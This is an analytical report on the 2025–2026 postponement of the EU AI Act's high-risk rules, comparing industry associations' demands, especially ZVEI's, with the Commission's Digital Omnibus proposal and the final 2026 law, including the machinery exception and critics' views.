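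The alliance also wrote that 15 of the 45 required standards had been published. That count must include documents other than the new European standards written for the Act, since the first of those was not published until July 2026. But the alliance had a good reason to ask for special consideration for small companies, because they have fewer lawyers and compliance staff to work out their own method when no standard exists.

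### How the demands differ

The table compares the start dates that would have resulted if the standards and other compliance tools had been ready at the end of 2026. It adds the two-year delay the company leaders requested to each original date and omits the requests to remove Annex I products from the Act.

| Demand | Annex III | Annex I, Section A | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original calendar | August 2026 | August 2027 | August 2025 |
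| European DIGITAL SME Alliance | August 2027 | August 2027 | No change |
| Company leaders | August 2028 | August 2029 | August 2027 |
| Bitkom | August 2028 or later | August 2029 or later | No change |
| BDI's 24 months | August 2028 or later | August 2029 or later | August 2027 |
| ZVEI | End of 2028 | End of 2028 | No change |

On these assumptions, ZVEI wanted a later start for recruitment and credit-scoring software than the company leaders did, but an earlier one for machinery and medical devices. If the standards slipped further, ZVEI's date would move with them, while the company leaders' dates would not change. The alliance's date would also move, but only once the tools were more than about a month late, because its request included a minimum date.

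The groups also disagreed about what the extra time was for. The alliance wanted time for companies to comply with the Act as it stood, and did not ask to exempt any products. The company leaders wanted time for simplification as well. ZVEI connected postponement to a revision of the law most openly in *Strengthening digital sovereignty* (2025), a paper with FIEEC, the French electrical and electronics federation, dated 13 November, six days before the Commission presented its proposal. The two associations again linked the transition period to the standards and asked for an exemption for industrial applications. They also wanted to stop the clock on the AI Act, the Data Act and the Cyber Resilience Act "in order to fundamentally reduce and revise" digital regulation. A pause for that purpose would have to last until lawmakers had agreed on new rules, even if the standards were ready sooner.

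## The Commission's response and the law of 2026

The Commission raised the possibility of a delay two weeks before ZVEI published its proposal. At a meeting of EU ministers in Luxembourg in early June 2025, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, said that if standards and guidelines were late, "we should not rule out postponing some parts of the AI Act". According to Andrews, in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*, she also thought the debate was doing harm, because uncertainty had made companies less willing to engage with the process.

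The governments at the meeting disagreed about whether to delay the rules. Czechia's deputy industry minister suggested postponing everything not yet in force by two years. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, was "very open" to reviewing longer deadlines because the standards were missing, Table.Media reported. Spain's minister supported simpler rules but not deregulation, and spoke of synchronising clocks instead of stopping them. Poland, which chaired the Council until the end of June, also favoured a delay. Denmark took over in July, and in the autumn it was still pressing for a pause.

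Kai Zenner, who runs the office of the German MEP Axel Voss, told Andrews that the Commission was divided too, with rival camps fighting each other. When the company leaders asked on 3 July for a two-year pause, the Commission declined for the time being to offer a general grace period, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. The rules on general-purpose AI took effect in August 2025 as planned. The Commission changed its position on high-risk systems within five months.

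### The proposal of November 2025

On 19 November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI. It said that companies lacked harmonised standards, guidance and compliance tools, and that member states were late in designating authorities and the bodies that assess products. ZVEI had made both points. But the Commission's consultations on its digital plans had also drawn 718 responses in the spring, 513 in the autumn and 106 from a panel of small and medium-sized companies, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025).

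The proposal tied the start of the high-risk duties to a Commission decision that companies had adequate support for compliance. The duties would apply to Annex III systems six months after that decision and to Annex I systems 12 months after it. Even without a decision, they would apply no later than 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

Only the Commission's decision, not the publication of a standard, could have started these periods, as the law firm Kennedys pointed out in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. The support could consist of harmonised standards, common specifications or the Commission's own guidelines, according to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*. The Commission might therefore have started the periods while companies were still waiting for some of the standards.

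The Commission had accepted ZVEI's idea of linking the start date to the standards, but not the 24 months ZVEI wanted. If the Commission had made its decision at the end of 2026, the duties would have applied to recruitment software from the middle of 2027 and to medical devices from the end of that year. ZVEI's formula would have delayed both until the end of 2028. The final dates also limited how long the duties could be delayed, which ZVEI's formula did not.

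The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment. It called the amendments technical and wrote that there were no policy options it could "meaningfully" test and compare. Yet several options were obvious, including fixed dates, longer or shorter preparation periods, and a delay for products alone. The Commission also expected no change in the Act's impact on fundamental rights, because the proposal did not change the substantive requirements or the range of regulated systems. That reasoning omits the effect of the delay, which would make people wait longer for protection and let more systems reach the market early enough to be exempt.

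### Why the Council and industry preferred fixed dates

The proposal made planning difficult because companies could not know when the Commission would decide, and a provider of credit-scoring software might then have had only six months to comply. In December 2025 the law firm William Fry advised companies to keep preparing for the original rules, since the proposal might not pass (*EU Digital Omnibus Proposal*).

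The Council and industry preferred fixed dates because they gave companies and authorities a definite deadline. Companies also benefited because the dates that became law were the latest ones the Commission had proposed, so an early decision could no longer shorten the delay. The disadvantage was that the duties would begin on those dates even if the standards were unfinished, as they would have under the Commission's proposal.

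The Council adopted its negotiating position on 13 March 2026, the day after ZVEI and 47 other associations called for a separate postponement law. The Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees adopted a joint report on 18 March, according to the Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026). Neither institution split the bill as the associations had asked. On 26 March the full Parliament adopted its position, which included moving all the product laws in Section A of Annex I to Section B, as ZVEI had wanted.

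### ZVEI's analysis of April 2026

ZVEI defended the move to Section B in *Industrielle KI im KI-Omnibus* on 30 April, a week before the negotiators reached a deal. By then it was arguing that postponement was not enough, because without a reform the problems would only be delayed.

ZVEI's main complaint was that manufacturers had to put the same product through two separate conformity assessments. This was overstated, because the AI Act already made its requirements part of the assessment under product law, as ZVEI acknowledged later in the same paper. Its criticism of that combined procedure was stronger, because the two laws still impose overlapping duties, and many notified bodies had not yet been approved for the AI Act, so manufacturers often could not use the procedure.

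ZVEI said that the AI Act conflicts with the medical device laws. They differ on what counts as a substantial change to a product and on how to treat risk: one approach is to minimise it, and the other is to weigh it against the benefit to patients. A manufacturer could therefore face contradictory requirements for one device. The Commission had proposed moving the medical device laws to Section B, and ZVEI took this as an admission that the existing arrangement did not provide legal certainty.

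ZVEI also gave more detailed cost figures than in 2025. It said the Commission had estimated additional compliance costs of up to €319,000 for one high-risk product, but only €23,850 to €40,400 if the company could use existing systems, such as those for risk management. The lower range is more relevant to established manufacturers, which already need such systems under product law. ZVEI thought the real costs were probably higher and noted that industrial AI usually sells in small numbers, which raises the cost per unit.

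ZVEI put the total cost of the existing system at €30 billion over five years, without showing the calculation. That would correspond to about 94,000 high-risk products at €319,000 each, or about 743,000 at €40,400 each. ZVEI did not say how many such products it expected, so the total is hard to assess.

Critics feared that moving products to Section B would leave a gap until the EU had written AI requirements into each product law. ZVEI replied that the existing rules were already hard to apply without standards and notified bodies, and that the Commission could add the requirements through delegated acts, which are faster to adopt than new laws. But rules that are hard to apply still impose duties, and if the EU removed them before the replacements were ready, manufacturers would have no AI-specific requirements to meet.

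### The agreement and the new dates

Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026. Besides the changes for industry, they added a ban on AI applications that create sexualised deepfakes, as Köver (2026) reported in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*. The European Parliament approved the law on 16 June. The Council approved it on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

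The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That was six days before the original start date for Annex III systems. The process took eight months from the Commission's proposal, far longer than it took to delay the sustainability rules.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postpones the high-risk rules by 16 months for Annex III systems, to 2 December 2027, and by 12 months for AI in products under Annex I, to 2 August 2028. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring older systems into compliance.

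If the remaining standards were finished at the end of 2026, companies would have 11 months to apply them to Annex III systems and 19 months to apply them to products. Both periods are shorter than ZVEI wanted, and the first is a month shorter than the minimum BDI considered necessary for a typical standard. The law's recitals call on the Commission to have the supporting measures in place in good time, but the dates do not move if it fails. The Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk were also still a draft when the law was published in July, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

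### The machinery exception

The Parliament had wanted to move all Section A products to Section B, but only the Machinery Regulation was moved. The Commission's November proposal had not included this change, so it came from the negotiations between the Parliament and the Council.

AI used as a safety component in a machine can still be classified as high-risk, but the AI Act's detailed duties no longer apply to it directly. Instead, the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, which it writes itself and which the Parliament or the Council can block. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. They must reflect the Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data, logs, human oversight, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

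According to EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, the change in Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 means that manufacturers should not, in practice, need separate assessments of an AI safety component under the AI Act and of the whole machine under the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP also stresses that the EU has not abandoned the requirements for high-risk AI in machines.

Even with the exception, machine builders still depend on the late standards. Until there are AI standards under the Machinery Regulation, they can obtain a presumption of conformity by following the standards written for the AI Act. If those are late as well, machine builders will have to meet the requirements in August 2028 without standards to help them.

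### What remained for medical devices and radio equipment

Medical devices and radio equipment, two other important product groups for ZVEI, stayed in Section A. From 2 August 2028, high-risk AI in these products must meet the AI Act's duties directly. But the law contains several changes that could make compliance easier.

By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where a product law already gives equal or better protection, so that manufacturers can be excused from the matching duty in the AI Act. This could help with ZVEI's complaint about duplicate risk management for medical devices, but how much depends on what the Commission recognises as equivalent. The Commission must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how companies can fit the AI requirements into their existing systems.

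The law narrows the high-risk category for radio equipment. A product is no longer high-risk if it needs outside assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as interference with other users of the radio spectrum. The definition of a safety component changed less. AI used only for convenience or to optimise performance is not a safety component unless a fault in it would endanger health or safety. Software that controls the speed of a robot arm, the kind of case ZVEI had complained about, could therefore still be a safety component.

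The law did not adopt ZVEI's fallback demand that self-assessment be allowed while the AI standards were missing. For some products, self-assessment still depends on AI standards or common specifications. The law does clarify that a product does not need a notified body merely because it contains high-risk AI.

The medical device associations on whose behalf ZVEI wrote to Berlin in September 2025 got more of what they wanted. Notified bodies can apply for approval under both the AI Act and a product law with a single application, if the product law provides for it. Under certain conditions, existing notified bodies may also assess high-risk AI before they have that approval, according to the German text of the law (*Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI*), but they must apply for it by 28 January 2028.

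The Commission must also request new standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and product law together. These are supposed to build on harmonised standards already cited in the Official Journal, so most of the work will have to wait for the AI standards that are still missing.

### Criticism of the result

The trade unionists Claes-Mikael Ståhl and Giulio Romani criticised the machinery exception with the example of a warehouse forklift whose AI is supposed to detect an imminent collision and apply the emergency brake. A colleague steps out from behind a stack of boxes, but the system does not recognise the person and does not brake. The driver gets no explanation, and the safety representative has no record that would show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

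Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, objected that safeguards against such failures would be on hold until August 2028. Manufacturers can follow the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. Ståhl and Romani also warned that a narrower definition of a safety component could exclude systems such as AI-supported braking. The definition adopted in 2026 should still cover the forklift's brake, because the brake's purpose is to prevent injury.

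The wait until 2028 results from the postponement, not from the machinery exception. If machinery had stayed in Section A, the AI Act's duties would have applied to the forklift from the same day. But under the exception, if the Commission does not finish the delegated act in time, general machinery law will apply without the specific requirements for high-risk AI. This is a serious possibility, because the EU has already missed many deadlines under the AI Act.

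Others thought the law did too little for companies. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considered the AI Act too demanding, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and said the EU was merely buying itself time. This criticism fits the rules for Annex III systems better than those for machinery, where the exception changed which law applies. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, wrote that industry found the EU's wider effort to loosen its digital rules too slow, while digital rights groups complained that it went too far.

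### ZVEI's demands and the final law

Parts of the law match ZVEI's requests, but that does not show that ZVEI caused them. Virkkunen and Wildberger had spoken of a possible delay before ZVEI published its June paper. The standards bodies had reported the delays themselves, and many other associations and several governments wanted more time. The law's recitals refer to consultations with stakeholders but do not name any association.

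The evidence of industry influence is stronger for the machinery exception. The Commission's proposal did not include it, and the Parliament backed a broader version two weeks after the 48 associations had asked for one. But ZVEI was only one of the 48, and the timing cannot show how much its own lobbying mattered. ZVEI's most distinctive demands, such as the 24-month period, did not become law.

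| Issue | What ZVEI asked for | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Final law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start for Annex III systems | 24 months after the standards are published | 6 months after a Commission decision, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| Start for AI in products | 24 months after the standards are published | 12 months after a Commission decision, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
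| Machinery | Removal from the direct high-risk regime | No change | Moved to Section B, with AI requirements due by 2 August 2028 |
| Medical devices and radio equipment | Removal from the direct high-risk regime | No change | Still in Section A, with possible relief from duplicate duties |
| Self-assessment while AI standards are missing | Allowed for all manufacturers | Not proposed | Not adopted |
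| Approval of notified bodies for medical devices | Shorter procedure | Single application | Single application where product law provides for it, and temporary powers for existing bodies |
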